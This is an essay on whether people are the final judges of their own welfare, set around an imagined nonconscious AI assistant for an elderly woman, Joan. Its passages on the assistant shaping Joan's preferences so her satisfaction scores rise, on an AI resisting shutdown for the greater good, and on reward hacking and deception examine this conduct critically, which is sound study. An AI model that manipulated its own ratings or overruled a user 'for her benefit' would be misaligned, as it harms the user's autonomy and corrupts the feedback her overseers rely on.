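# Keeping conscious minds as final judges of their own welfare

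## A system without experience, and the people it serves

One proposal for keeping capable AI systems faithful to the people they serve is to make those people the final judges of their own welfare. Their judgement would settle what the system may do, even if it is sometimes wrong. The system would go by what people say about how they are faring, what they approve of after thinking it over, what they agree to beforehand, and what they stop or change while the system is acting. The proposal is especially relevant if the system feels nothing, because then only the people have lives that can feel good or bad. It raises philosophical questions, such as what welfare is and who can have it. It also raises engineering questions, because a system that learns from people's judgements also affects the people who make them.

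### Experience and welfare

Subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to be in a mental state, such as tasting coffee or having a toothache. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish it from access consciousness, which requires only that a system can use information to reason, speak and guide its actions. They allow that AI systems may already have some access consciousness. A program might therefore track its own internal state and describe it correctly, but this would not establish whether it felt anything.

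A nonconscious system has no subjective experience, so nothing feels good or bad to it. This definition doesn't limit ability, so such a system could plan a week, hold a conversation or manage a hospital ward. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) explains that many philosophers reserve the word "sentience" for experience that feels good or bad. A nonconscious system therefore lacks sentience too.

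Welfare is how well a life goes for the being that lives it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls this "wellbeing" and sets out the three main theories of it. Hedonists hold that a life goes better with more pleasure and less pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes better the more the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that it goes better the more it contains of things worth having in themselves, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement.

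In ordinary life the three theories mostly agree, so philosophers use unusual cases to distinguish them. The best known is the experience machine, a device that gives its user unlimited pleasure but prevents them from ever again satisfying a desire in the real world. Many people judge life inside it considerably worse than life outside. This judgment is a problem for hedonism, and it is also relevant to any machine whose job is to keep someone content.

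### Why some people want AI to feel nothing

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants engineers to build nonconscious AI on purpose. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) argues that nobody can show that a given AI system lacks consciousness, because scientists have many theories of consciousness and agree on none of them. He therefore proposes designing systems to which as few of these theories as possible could apply. He calls such designs qualiaphobic, after "qualia", the philosopher's word for felt qualities.

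Hoel's model for a system without experience is the lookup table, a stored list that pairs every input with an output. Most theories tie consciousness to internal processes, such as feedback loops or a shared workspace that broadcasts information to many processes. A lookup table has almost none, so it could be conscious only under a theory based on outward behaviour alone. Hoel argues that such theories are untestable, trivial or at odds with the evidence that consciousness depends on brain activity. He concludes that the closer engineers can bring a neural network to a lookup table while keeping its outputs roughly the same, the fewer theories there are under which it could be conscious. Some existing techniques go part of the way, such as compressing a network into a shallower one or replacing some of its arithmetic with stored tables. He also suggests building networks that cannot bind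 information into a unified experience, and removing the particular structures that popular theories associate with consciousness. He leaves open whether any of this would be practical in the largest models, and grants that some consciousness might survive in a form that nobody anticipated.

Systems without experience could not suffer, however many copies people ran and however grim the work. Hoel's examples of grim work include searching seized data for images of child abuse, which a society might reasonably hesitate to impose on a feeling being. He also thinks these systems would have no welfare of their own to set against ours. He worries that an AI system, or its human advocates, might conclude that machine welfare outweighs human welfare so heavily that people ought to give way. Philosophers call a being whose gains swamp everyone else's a utility monster. A system with no welfare could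 not be one, and it would have no selfish reason to resist being shut down or altered. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who doubts that AI will become conscious, warns in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that if people grant AI systems legal rights, they may be unable to turn the systems off, even ones that act against human interests.

Hoel expects nonconscious AI to show somewhat less reward hacking (scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was for) and deception, because a system would reason more clearly if it were plain whose welfare counts. But he does not claim that it would be safe. He concedes that both problems would remain, along with human misuse, and that a self-improving system might come to deceive people in ways nobody could detect. He also concedes in a footnote that a nonconscious system could have unselfish reasons to resist shutdown, such as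 serving the greater good. This matters a good deal for the idea of people as final judges, because it means that a system without feelings could still overrule someone for her own benefit.

### Two open disputes

Researchers disagree about whether any present AI system is nonconscious. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi wrote that researchers should assume by default that "AI is not conscious and should not be treated as such". Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects to one of their three arguments, which separates intelligence from consciousness. He argues that they define intelligence too broadly, as doing or performing functions. Anything a scientist could measure in a machine would then count as more intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness, so the definition settles the question before any experiment.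 He is equally doubtful of confident claims that today's AI is conscious.

Forecasts also vary. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. NDTV's *Could Machines Become Conscious?* quotes Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, as saying they do not know whether AI models are conscious.

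Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, tried to show where the disagreement comes from. They sorted the theories by the level of description each treats as decisive, from outward behaviour through computation and physical causal structure to the living body and its surroundings. They then built a statistical model that combines a reader's confidence in each level with the evidence at that level. A human scored 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00, while current language models scored anywhere from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and does not estimate the real probability. Asking a language model whether it has feelings would not help much either, because developers train these models to reproduce human talk, which is full of reports of feeling.

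The other dispute is about whether welfare requires experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it doesn't. They point out that most philosophers of welfare accept that some goods, such as satisfied desires and knowledge, do not consist in experience. On the leading accounts of desire and knowledge, a being can have both without having experiences. If a being has welfare whenever it can possess one of these goods, a nonconscious agent could have welfare.

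An opponent can reply that nothing is good for a being unless it can feel something. Against this view, they imagine an agent that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experience, and then add one unchanging experience of a blank white field. It seems strange, they say, that adding the white field should make the agent's satisfied desires good for it. It does seem strange, but a philosopher with firm intuitions about feeling may just conclude that the blank field was the wrong kind of experience to add.

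Others leave the possibility open but endorse it less firmly. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues suggest that robust agency, which involves capacities such as planning and reasoning, could be a second basis for moral importance, alongside consciousness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system without sentience could in principle be a person with valid claims on others if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, though they do not think any present system qualifies. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts that collected reasons on both sides, the respondents who tied welfare to experience said very little about other possible bases for it.

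If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, Hoel's designs would prevent suffering but might still leave machines with some kind of interests. Neither dispute concerns the people the machines serve, whose capacity for welfare nobody doubts.

### The household assistant

Suppose that Joan, who is eighty-two and lives alone, has a household assistant, a nonconscious system that runs through speakers, a screen and a locked pill dispenser. It manages her social contact by chatting with her, putting calls through, and arranging visits from her daughter and lifts to a Thursday card game. It manages her medication by releasing tablets at set hours and reminding her to take them. It also manages her daily routine, from the morning alarm to meals, walks and bedtime. The manufacturer adjusts the assistant's behaviour according to how satisfied Joan seems.

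Joan is invented, but companionship from software is already common. NDTV's *Can AI Become Conscious?* cites a July 2026 YouGov survey in which 18% of American adults under 30 said they had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot. According to a study in the journal *AI and Ethics*, described in the same article, people who take an AI system to be conscious risk emotional dependence and reduced autonomy, whether or not the system is conscious.

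### What the served person can do

Joan has four ways of directing the assistant, and they differ mainly in when they happen.

A report is what a person says or signals about how she feels or how satisfied she is. She can give one at any moment, whether as a long answer to "How did you sleep?" or a thumbs-up on the screen. Reports are convenient to learn from because they are frequent and easy to give, but they can be wrong, since people sometimes misread their own feelings. A report also does not by itself give permission for anything, so when Joan says she is lonely, the assistant should not take that as a request to telephone her neighbours.

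Reflective endorsement is approval that a person gives, or would give, after informed and unhurried thought. It can come at any stage. Joan might think a plan over for a week before it starts, or look back over a month and decide whether she is glad of how it went. Information matters as much as time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a person who wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing that she is allergic to cherries. She would accept the slice if offered, but not if someone told her about the allergy. Joan's reports can differ from her considered view in the same way. She may give every evening of chat with the assistant a thumbs-up and still decide, on reflection, that she would rather have spent some of those evenings with her card group.

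Consent is permission given before an action by someone who understands what will happen and is free to refuse. If Joan's doctor suggests moving a tablet from morning to evening, the assistant has to explain the change and wait for her answer, and she has to be able to say no without losing her lifts to the card game. Neither silence nor a cheerful report the next day would count as consent.

Correction means that a person stops, reverses or redirects what the system is doing after it has begun to act. Joan can tell the assistant to stop reading her the news at breakfast, to restore a visit it has cancelled, or to keep arranging walks but choose a flatter route. She can also correct something she consented to earlier, once she has found out what it is like to live with. She can stop some things but not reverse them. For example, she can't undo taking a tablet once she has swallowed it.

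All four depend on what Joan feels, believes and wants, and the assistant can influence each of these. Shaping occurs when a system changes the reports, beliefs or preferences by which it is judged, whether on purpose or as a by-product of training. Suppose the assistant starts its evening chat around the time Joan's daughter usually rings. The daughter gradually calls less often, Joan gets used to the new arrangement, and by spring she says she prefers the assistant's company. She means it, and her satisfaction scores have gone up. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training that favours whatever came before a good score can give a system an incentive to influence its own judges. Shaping can also be harmless or welcome, as when the assistant truthfully tells Joan that a tablet causes her dizziness and she changes her mind about taking it at breakfast.

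The assistant depends on Joan's judgement to establish what is good for her. What it does each day alters that judgement.

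## What makes a person the final judge of their own welfare

Suppose a software assistant records that Joan sleeps badly, talks less than she did in the autumn and has missed three Thursday card games, and it calculates that she is probably lonely. When it asks her, Joan says she is perfectly content. The assistant's designers have to decide whether her answer settles the matter and, if so, why, because different reasons for trusting her lead to different instructions for the assistant.

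A person might be the final judge of their own welfare for any of three reasons. Their judgement that their life is going well might itself make it true. They might have better evidence about their life than anyone else has. Or they might have a right to decide even when they are wrong.

### When judging makes it so

The psychologist David Myers made the boldest claim in 2000, when he wrote that the "final judge" of a person's subjective well-being is, by definition, whoever lives inside their skin. In *What Can We Learn From Happiness Surveys?*, Skidelsky quotes him together with Michael Argyle, who wrote in his textbook on happiness that people who say they are happy are happy. If that is right, Joan cannot be mistaken and the sensors add nothing. But Myers was writing about how happy a person feels, and someone in an experience machine may feel wonderful, so we need another argument to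 get from feeling to welfare.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), holds that a life goes well for a person when she can endorse it by her own priorities. He objects that the classical hedonists overrule her. If welfare is pleasant sensation, she must always prefer more of it. If welfare is enjoyment, she must not mind whether her friends are real or only seem real, provided she enjoys them equally. Sumner keeps one hedonist idea, that nothing can make a life better or worse without affecting the person's experience, directly or indirectly. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) classes this kind of satisfaction with one's life as a cognitive state, one that involves reasoning, and so separates it from both pleasure and desire.

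*What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) sets out and criticises two conditions that Sumner added in his 1996 book. The information condition is that a person's happiness must not rest on false beliefs about the parts of her life that matter to her. She knows enough when no further information would change her evaluation. The autonomy condition is that her standards must not come from coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

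A stock example for the information condition is a businessman who reaches the end of his life delighted with his loving family, good name and thriving firm. He never knew that his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling. If he learned the truth, he might call those years a farce or say they were great anyway, and Sumner would accept either verdict. The autonomy condition deals with people such as the hopeless beggar or the dominated housewife, who may report satisfaction only because they have learned to expect very little.

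Petersen thinks the information condition fails for bad feelings. A stranger points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away, and the gun turns out to be a toy. You would not have been terrified if you had known, so on Sumner's conditions your terror did not lower your welfare, which is hard to believe. Likewise, if Joan were miserable because she wrongly thought her daughter had forgotten her birthday, her misery would not lower her welfare. One could repair the theory by applying the conditions only to a person's verdict on her life and counting bad feelings as bad whatever their cause, but then her verdict would no longer fully determine her welfare. Petersen also asks which verdict counts when a person gives several informed ones that disagree, a problem discussed in the next section.

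The autonomy condition is the more awkward of the two for a designer. If the assistant has slowly lowered Joan's expectations of human company, then on Sumner's account her contentment is no longer authoritative about her welfare. The assistant doesn't become the authority instead, because Sumner gives no reason to think a machine's judgment can replace the one Joan would have reached by her own standards.

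### Better evidence than anyone else's

John Stuart Mill makes a more modest claim in *On Liberty* (1859). *Affective Ignorance* (Jäger, 2009) quotes his statement that the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances that immeasurably surpass anyone else's. This claim requires only that people be better placed to judge than whoever wants to overrule them, not that they be infallible. Mill also thought that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

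Mill had neighbours and legislators in mind, and they see very little of anyone's life. Joan's assistant is with her from the morning alarm until bedtime and can keep a record of all of it. Mill's comparison may still favour her, but someone would have to make it again with the assistant included. If her authority rests on evidence alone, she could lose it to a better instrument.

### A right to be wrong

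Mill also has an argument that does not depend on who knows best. Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from a passage in which Mill denies that anyone may compel a person to do something because it will make him happier. Dworkin points out that Mill's "one very simple principle" is really at least two: that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, and that a person's own good never does. By the second, it would be wrong to make Joan go to her card game even if she would come home happier.

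In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg distinguishes four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself. A final judge of their own welfare would have autonomy in the last sense. The capacity comes in degrees, but sovereignty, as Feinberg uses the word, is absolute within a person's own boundaries. He compares a sovereign person to an independent country, which governs itself by right, unlike a region with home rule, which a central government can grant and take back. If the manufacturer lets Joan have the last word only because her word has proved accurate so far, she has something like home rule.

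The comparison with countries fails in one respect, which Feinberg thinks helps his case. Outsiders may intervene when a state sets out to exterminate some of its own people, because those people have rights. The parts of a person, which are desires, values and organs, have no rights, so nobody can justify overriding Joan by claiming to protect her wish for company.

Feinberg admits that he cannot prove any of this and that the boundaries of the personal domain are "entirely obscure and controversial". In a later book, which *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes, he reasons that a person's life belongs to that person and no one else, so that person must decide "for better or worse" what to do with it wherever other people's interests are not directly involved.

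A person's right to decide does not oblige others to keep quiet. Mill expressly allowed people to reason and plead with someone whose choices worried them, but not to force that person. Others can therefore speak up when an old woman has failed to notice that she is lonely, which makes it less cold to leave the decision to her.

### How people get their own feelings wrong

Much work in philosophy and psychology suggests that people misjudge how they feel, both at the time and in retrospect. Haybron argues in *Do we know how happy we are?* that widespread, serious errors of this kind are a real possibility. Moods in particular can greatly affect what an experience is like even when the person cannot detect them.

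One of his examples, which Jäger takes up, is an experiment that Evans and Johnson published in 2000. People worked for three hours in a simulated office, some with low-level background noise. The noisy group showed more bodily and behavioural signs of stress, but their answers about whether they felt bothered, tense or relaxed matched those of the quiet group. In an earlier, shorter study, less experienced office workers had reported more stress in noise. Jäger concludes that the experienced workers had adapted to the strain and no longer perceived it. A reasonable reply, which the experiment cannot rule out, is that they had stopped minding the noise while their bodies went on reacting to it.

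Schwitzgebel (2007) goes further in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, arguing that people are poor judges of their current experience even when they reflect on it carefully. In his example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He looks inward, honestly trying to find out, and sees no anger. He then says that he was wrong, as he usually is in these situations, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects. He grants that his self-image gets in the way, which makes this a less than ideal test, but adds that judgements about emotion nearly always have this problem. He also grants that some judgements about experience are too obvious to get wrong easily, such as that one is having an experience of red while looking at a bright red object in good light. A bad toothache is surely just as hard to misjudge, but mild, long-standing loneliness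 seems easier to get wrong, as his anger was.

Jäger asks exactly what people are supposed to know about their emotions. He considers two claims in particular:

- **Self-intimation:** if a person is in an emotional state, she believes that she is, and if she isn't in it, she believes that she isn't.
- **Infallibility:** if she believes that she is in the state, she is, and if she believes that she isn't, she isn't.

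For anyone who avoids flatly contradictory beliefs, self-intimation entails infallibility. If Joan is not content, then by self-intimation she believes that she is not, and if she is consistent, she does not also believe that she is. So if Joan is consistent and believes she is content, she is. A sound counterexample to infallibility in a consistent person therefore also refutes self-intimation.

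His best counterexamples are people whom psychologists call repressors. They score low on a questionnaire about anxiety and very high on one about socially approved conduct, which has items such as never hesitating to go out of one's way to help someone in trouble. Researchers found that repressors sincerely believed their flattering answers. The researchers then exposed them to upsetting material, including film of industrial accidents. Measures such as heart rate and skin conductance rose at least as much in repressors as in other people, but the repressors reported little or no distress.

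A sceptic can say that a racing heart is not an emotion. Jäger replies that openly anxious people in the same experiments had similar bodily reactions and did describe themselves as emotionally aroused, so the sceptic has to explain what the repressors were going through if it was not an emotion. This is a fair answer, but it relies on other people's reports to interpret the repressors' bodily reactions.

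Skidelsky describes a man on a positive-thinking course who has to repeat that every day in every way he is getting a little better. After a while he says it spontaneously, and he gives himself 8 out of 10 on happiness questionnaires. In sober moments he admits that the slogan isn't true. Skidelsky thinks it plausible that the man is not really happy, because happiness involves beliefs about one's life and he does not sincerely hold the belief that cheers him. But one could just as well say he is happy for a bad reason. Even Skidelsky accepts that people are probably reliable about their own happiness in general.

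These cases are enough to refute Myers and Argyle's claim of infallibility, since one clear mistake disproves it. They are a weaker objection to Sumner, who is concerned with whether a person endorses her life. *The Elements of Well-Being* notes that someone who feels satisfied can be deluded about nearly everything except whether he feels satisfied. But the cases still matter to Sumner's view. If Joan is lonely without having noticed, she lacks a fact about a part of her life that matters to her, and she may stop endorsing her life once she learns it.

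These stories weaken Mill's argument from evidence the most, because in some of them somebody else knew better. Jäger retells one about O'Reilly, a lecturer so absorbed in a curriculum meeting that he doesn't realise he is furious until his colleagues mention it. But O'Reilly comes to agree with his colleagues, Schwitzgebel agrees with his wife, and the positive thinker has his sober moments. In each case we call the man's earlier judgement a mistake in large part because of his own later judgement. The office workers and the repressors made no such admission, so it is much harder to be sure that they were mistaken.

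None of this touches the right to decide, which never depended on Joan's being accurate.

### Could the assistant know better?

Suppose the engineers want to estimate loneliness from sound and movement. A recording of Joan's kitchen doesn't come labelled "lonely", so they would have to record many people, ask them how lonely they felt, and fit a model that predicts the answers. Their first evidence that the model works would be that its predictions match what people say. So it is puzzling how they could ever use it to show that someone's answer was wrong.

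Skidelsky compares this puzzle to one that thermometers once presented, drawing on Hasok Chang's history of temperature measurement. Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch, and they could trust a new thermometer only because it mostly agreed with what they felt. Once they trusted it, they could measure finer differences, and temperatures that would burn or numb a hand. They could also correct their sense of touch. An object feels colder to a hot hand than to a cold one, for example, but a thermometer shows that its temperature has not changed. Yet under what Chang calls the "principle of respect", a new measure has to mostly agree with the one it replaces, or nobody has grounds for saying that it measures the same thing.

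The assistant's model is in the same position as the thermometer. It might learn a pattern of broken sleep and shortened conversations from thousands of people who said they were lonely, detect that pattern in Joan on a day when she says she is content, and correctly classify her as lonely. But its makers could not conclude that people are mostly wrong about whether they are lonely, because then most of the answers used to build the model would be wrong too, and they would have no reason to think the pattern had anything to do with loneliness.

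Skidelsky himself uses the comparison to limit what reports can show. The happiness survey is the new instrument, and everyday judgement is the hand. He describes a study by Oswald and Wu that ranked Louisiana high among American states for life satisfaction, despite Hurricane Katrina. They found that it had also ranked high before the storm, and in a separate ranking of mental health. They still urged caution, because the people who stayed were not a random sample. In Skidelsky's view, they were trusting common sense about hurricanes over the survey. He holds that words, behaviour and circumstances are all signs of happiness, and that words don't automatically take priority.

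If he is right, engineers could calibrate a model partly on whether people smile, go out, and see their friends, and let it depart further from what people say. They still couldn't drop people's reports altogether, because reports are one of the three things that give the word "happy" its meaning.

The calibration argument is strong against a system that would replace people's reports wholesale, but it protects Joan herself rather poorly. It requires the system to agree with people's reports only "by and large", and nobody has said how many corrections are too many. A system could also learn to distrust whole kinds of report, such as what repressors say under threat or the "I'm fine" that parents tell their children, as long as enough other evidence supported the correction. It could even agree with ten thousand other users and overrule Joan every time. The argument also depends on the reports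 being reasonably accurate to begin with, and reports from people whom the system has already influenced would be a poor standard.

The reason for deferring to people's reports might also weaken with time. Nobody checks a modern thermometer against a hand, because physicists have a theory of what temperature is. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness that would let them measure loneliness without relying on people's reports, though they might develop one. Until they do, a nonconscious system depends on those reports even more than a human observer does. Joan's daughter can draw on her own experience of loneliness, which may be a poor guide to her mother's, but the assistant has no such experience.

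### What to do when Joan says she is content

If Myers were right, Joan would be content by definition, so the assistant should delete the reading. The evidence of error makes this a bad rule.

Sumner's view leads to a better approach. The assistant should tell Joan what it has recorded, including the missed card games and the broken sleep, and ask again. If she considers all this and still says that her life suits her, the assistant should accept her answer. But if the assistant may have lowered her standards, it can't rule that out itself, so someone else who knows Joan should talk to her.

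If Joan's authority rests on evidence, the assistant should treat what she says as one source among several and go by whichever has the better record on this question. Usually that will be Joan's word. But suppose that on five earlier occasions she denied being lonely, the sensors indicated otherwise, and she later said the sensors had been right. The sixth time they disagree, the assistant should believe the sensors. If evidence is all that counts, it could then arrange a visit that she has just said she doesn't want. The section on correction covers how to calculate how confident a system must be before it stops deferring.

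If Joan has a right to decide, the assistant may believe whatever the evidence supports, but it may not act on that belief against her wishes. It can tell her that she seems lonely and offer to ring her daughter. If she says no, it must not make the call, even if it is nearly certain that she would enjoy it. The right ends where other people's interests are directly involved. As Feinberg admits, the boundaries are obscure, which is a practical difficulty here because Joan's daughter might well want to know that her mother seems lonely.

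A designer can follow both of the last two rules, because the argument from evidence is about what the assistant should believe, while the right to decide is about what it may do. An assistant built on both would keep improving its estimate of how Joan feels, tell her the estimate when she wants it, and leave the decision about the telephone to her.

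## Choosing which judgement to follow and how to ask for it

Leaving a decision to Joan is easy if she has one opinion about it, but often she has several. In August she tells the assistant she would like to join a Sunday walking group. On the first walk, in drizzle, she is cold and wants to go home. That evening she tells her daughter it was lovely. A week later, after looking at the winter dates and thinking about her knees, she decides that once a month would suit her. The assistant would have booked every Sunday if it had followed her request in August, and called a taxi to take her home if it had followed how she felt on the walk.

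Joan has told the assistant what she wanted beforehand (her prior preference), how she felt in the moment, what she concluded later and what she endorsed on reflection. A designer has to decide which of these counts, and when.

People disagree with themselves like this for ordinary reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence from psychology and economics. People have passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and general values that can conflict. They give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so someone may plan to wait for a larger reward and then take the smaller one when it is within reach. Hunger and arousal change what they want. After choosing, they often come to value the chosen option more, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Joan may judge the walk warmly partly because she went on it.

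### The cold-water experiment

People's later judgement of an experience can differ from how it felt at the time. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues published in 1993 as *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two students each went through two unpleasant trials. In the short one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but a little less so. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 69% chose the long one.

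The long trial contains everything in the short trial plus half a minute of extra discomfort, so it comes out worse however one adds up the students' feelings from moment to moment. Kahneman's explanation was that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and take little notice of how long it lasted.

If a nonconscious system had to pick a trial for these students, their feelings during the trials would favour the short one, but their later judgement would favour the long one. It would be sensible to tell them first that the opening minute was the same in both. Many would presumably switch to the short trial, and their reflective endorsement would then agree with their feelings at the time. But a student who still preferred the long trial because she wanted a memory that ends well would not obviously be mistaken.

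The result matters for any system that collects ratings at the end of an experience. The assistant could raise Joan's rating of a dull evening by playing her favourite song in the last five minutes, even though the evening as a whole would be nearly as dull.

### Sunstein and Sugden on being "better off, as judged by themselves"

In the cold-water experiment, we can point to a fact that the students had lost track of. Choosing between two of a person's judgements is harder when she has all the facts, and harder still when whoever is helping her has influenced one of them. The economist Robert Sugden and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued about this in connection with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option or much changing what the options cost. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had written in their book *Nudge* (2008) that they aimed to make choosers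 "better off, as judged by themselves".

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". Sometimes they mean what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists call these choices latent preferences. Sugden objects that this pictures a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that nobody has given good reason to think the inner agent exists. Its defenders also have no independent way of telling which choices are errors. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria where people eat more of whatever is at the front of the display, and they recommend arranging the food so that people choose as they would without errors of reasoning. But if the display also affects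 people who make no errors, the recommendation gives no way to decide where to put each food.

At other times the phrase refers to people who admit to a lack of self-control. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted this nudge, but doubts that most cases are like it. He imagines a questionnaire for Jane, who is overweight and usually picks cake over fruit. She could say that she can't resist the cake, but she could also say that she doesn't care about living to a great age, that experts keep changing their advice, or that her fat grandparents had very long lives. Only by giving the first answer would she admit to failing by her own standards. He guesses that people would mostly give the others, though he never ran the questionnaire.

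Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied by sorting nudges into three kinds:

- **The person already has a clear preference.** Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. He is glad to get them.
- **The person has a self-control problem and knows it.** Ted wishes he could stop smoking. Graphic pictures on the packets upset him so much that he stops, and he is glad.
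- **The person has no settled preference, or the nudge changes it.** Whichever way the nudge goes, the person approves afterwards.

His main example of the last kind is Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation with both benefits and risks. His doctor advises him to have it and stresses how much he could lose by refusing, and Thomas agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises him against it and stresses how much he could lose by going ahead, and Thomas agrees to that too. He is content with his decision in both worlds. Another example is Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. In her parallel world, she starts in an expensive plan with generous cover and likes that equally well.

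Sunstein concedes that the criterion can't settle these cases and that there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis". That means either asking directly what would be good for Thomas or finding out what informed people usually choose when they have to decide actively. He maintains that the criterion still helps because it rules out some nudges. For example, when Gretchen's employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, she starts eating salad and likes it. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed the criterion.

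In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) denies that Thomas has even acquired a new preference. Thomas's judgement depends on context, and the doctor's emphasis is one context among several. Shortly before the operation, he might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. The designer of the nudge cannot use his judgement to decide which context to put him in, because his judgement varies with the context. To choose between his judgements, she would need something like his latent preferences, which Sugden thinks have no basis in psychology.

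The two also disagreed about how many people recognise their own lack of self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden answered that the question was very easy to say yes to, since it covered any issue, large or small, in any part of life. It also opened with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He suggested looking at what people do when offered a way to restrain themselves. According to a news report he cites, customers of a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users were using a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one account per 900 users each week, which suggests the problem is real but doesn't show how many people have it.

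Sugden has the better argument about Thomas, and Sunstein had already conceded much of it. Sunstein's remaining point is that the criterion rules out nudges people dislike afterwards. That is sound for a cafeteria manager, who can't do much to make Gretchen like lettuce, but the criterion gives less protection against a system that talks to someone every day. Joan got used to evening chats with the assistant, came to prefer them to her daughter's calls, and approved of the result. She might have approved just as much if the assistant had spent those months encouraging her to see her card group.

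Sugden also notices another ambiguity in Sunstein's position. Sunstein writes that people's own judgements are the "lodestar", and then that welfare is the lodestar and their judgements are a good way to test for it. On the second version, an expert with better evidence could in principle overrule Thomas. Joan's designers faced the same choice between treating her word as evidence and treating it as decisive.

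In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) defends nudging without appealing to hidden preferences. He agrees with Sugden that people often make up their preferences as they choose, and proposes judging nudges by prudential rules of thumb, which hold for most people but not everyone. Putting healthier food at the front of a cafeteria will do little harm and probably benefit many, even though nobody can know whether it benefits a particular customer. This approach is reasonable for a government, which can't interview every customer, but it would be a poor way to treat Joan, because the assistant can ask her. The assistant could use rules of thumb to choose its starting settings, such as ringing her daughter at a regular hour, and then let Joan change them.

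### What counts as reflection

Reflective endorsement can look the same as latent preference. If it means whatever an ideally rational Joan would want, Sugden's objection applies to it in full. A designer can avoid the objection by treating reflective endorsement as the result of a procedure that the real Joan goes through, and by specifying what information she gets, how long she has, and who asks the questions.

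**Information.** False beliefs are the easiest problem to correct, as in the cherry pie case. For instance, the assistant should tell Joan that her daughter used to ring five evenings a week and now rings once.

But Thomas's doctor could have influenced his answer without telling him anything false, through the choice and wording of true facts. As Kanwal and Tran point out, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the two rates carry the same information. So Thomas should hear what he could lose by having the operation and by refusing it, and on another day he should hear them in the opposite order. If he gives the same answer both times, the doctor's emphasis probably didn't decide it. If his answer changes, he hasn't yet reflectively endorsed either course, and the doctor shouldn't claim that he has.

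Sugden could reply that hearing both sides is just one more context, with no special authority. A partial answer is to let Thomas say what he wants to know and whom he wants to consult, so that he at least chooses the context himself, but someone may have influenced that choice too. The procedure makes the worst cases less likely, but it doesn't prove that he had a true preference.

**Time.** Joan needs long enough for a mood to pass and, if possible, for consequences to appear. During the walk, she couldn't have known that her knees would ache for two days. But waiting longer isn't always better, because she still lives with the assistant and it can keep influencing her. Some decisions also can't wait for consequences. Thomas, for example, has to decide before the operation.

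People mostly reflect on what someone brings to their attention. "Did you enjoy our chat?" and "Who would you have liked to talk to tonight?" are both fair questions, but they lead Joan to think about different things. If the assistant writes all the questions, it can get a favourable answer without saying anything untrue. Joan should be able to add her own questions, and someone with no stake in the assistant's ratings should write some of the rest.

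A system often can't stop to ask, so it has to predict what a person would say after this kind of reflection. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies on such predictions. It says that whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends a good deal on whether the user, on reflection, would endorse that reliance. Such a prediction is only a guess about the judge's verdict, so Joan must be able to reject it when she hears it.

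### Looking back from the end

A designer might hope to avoid much of this by waiting until the end and asking the person whether she is glad of how things went. Kanwal and Tran express this idea mathematically. In their framework, the situation an AI system acts on includes the person's preferences and beliefs as well as the outside world. What she wants and believes at the next step depends on what she wants and believes now, the state of the world, what the system does, and how its designers present information and options to her. The system estimates her well-being over the whole course of events and tries to increase it while staying within certain limits.

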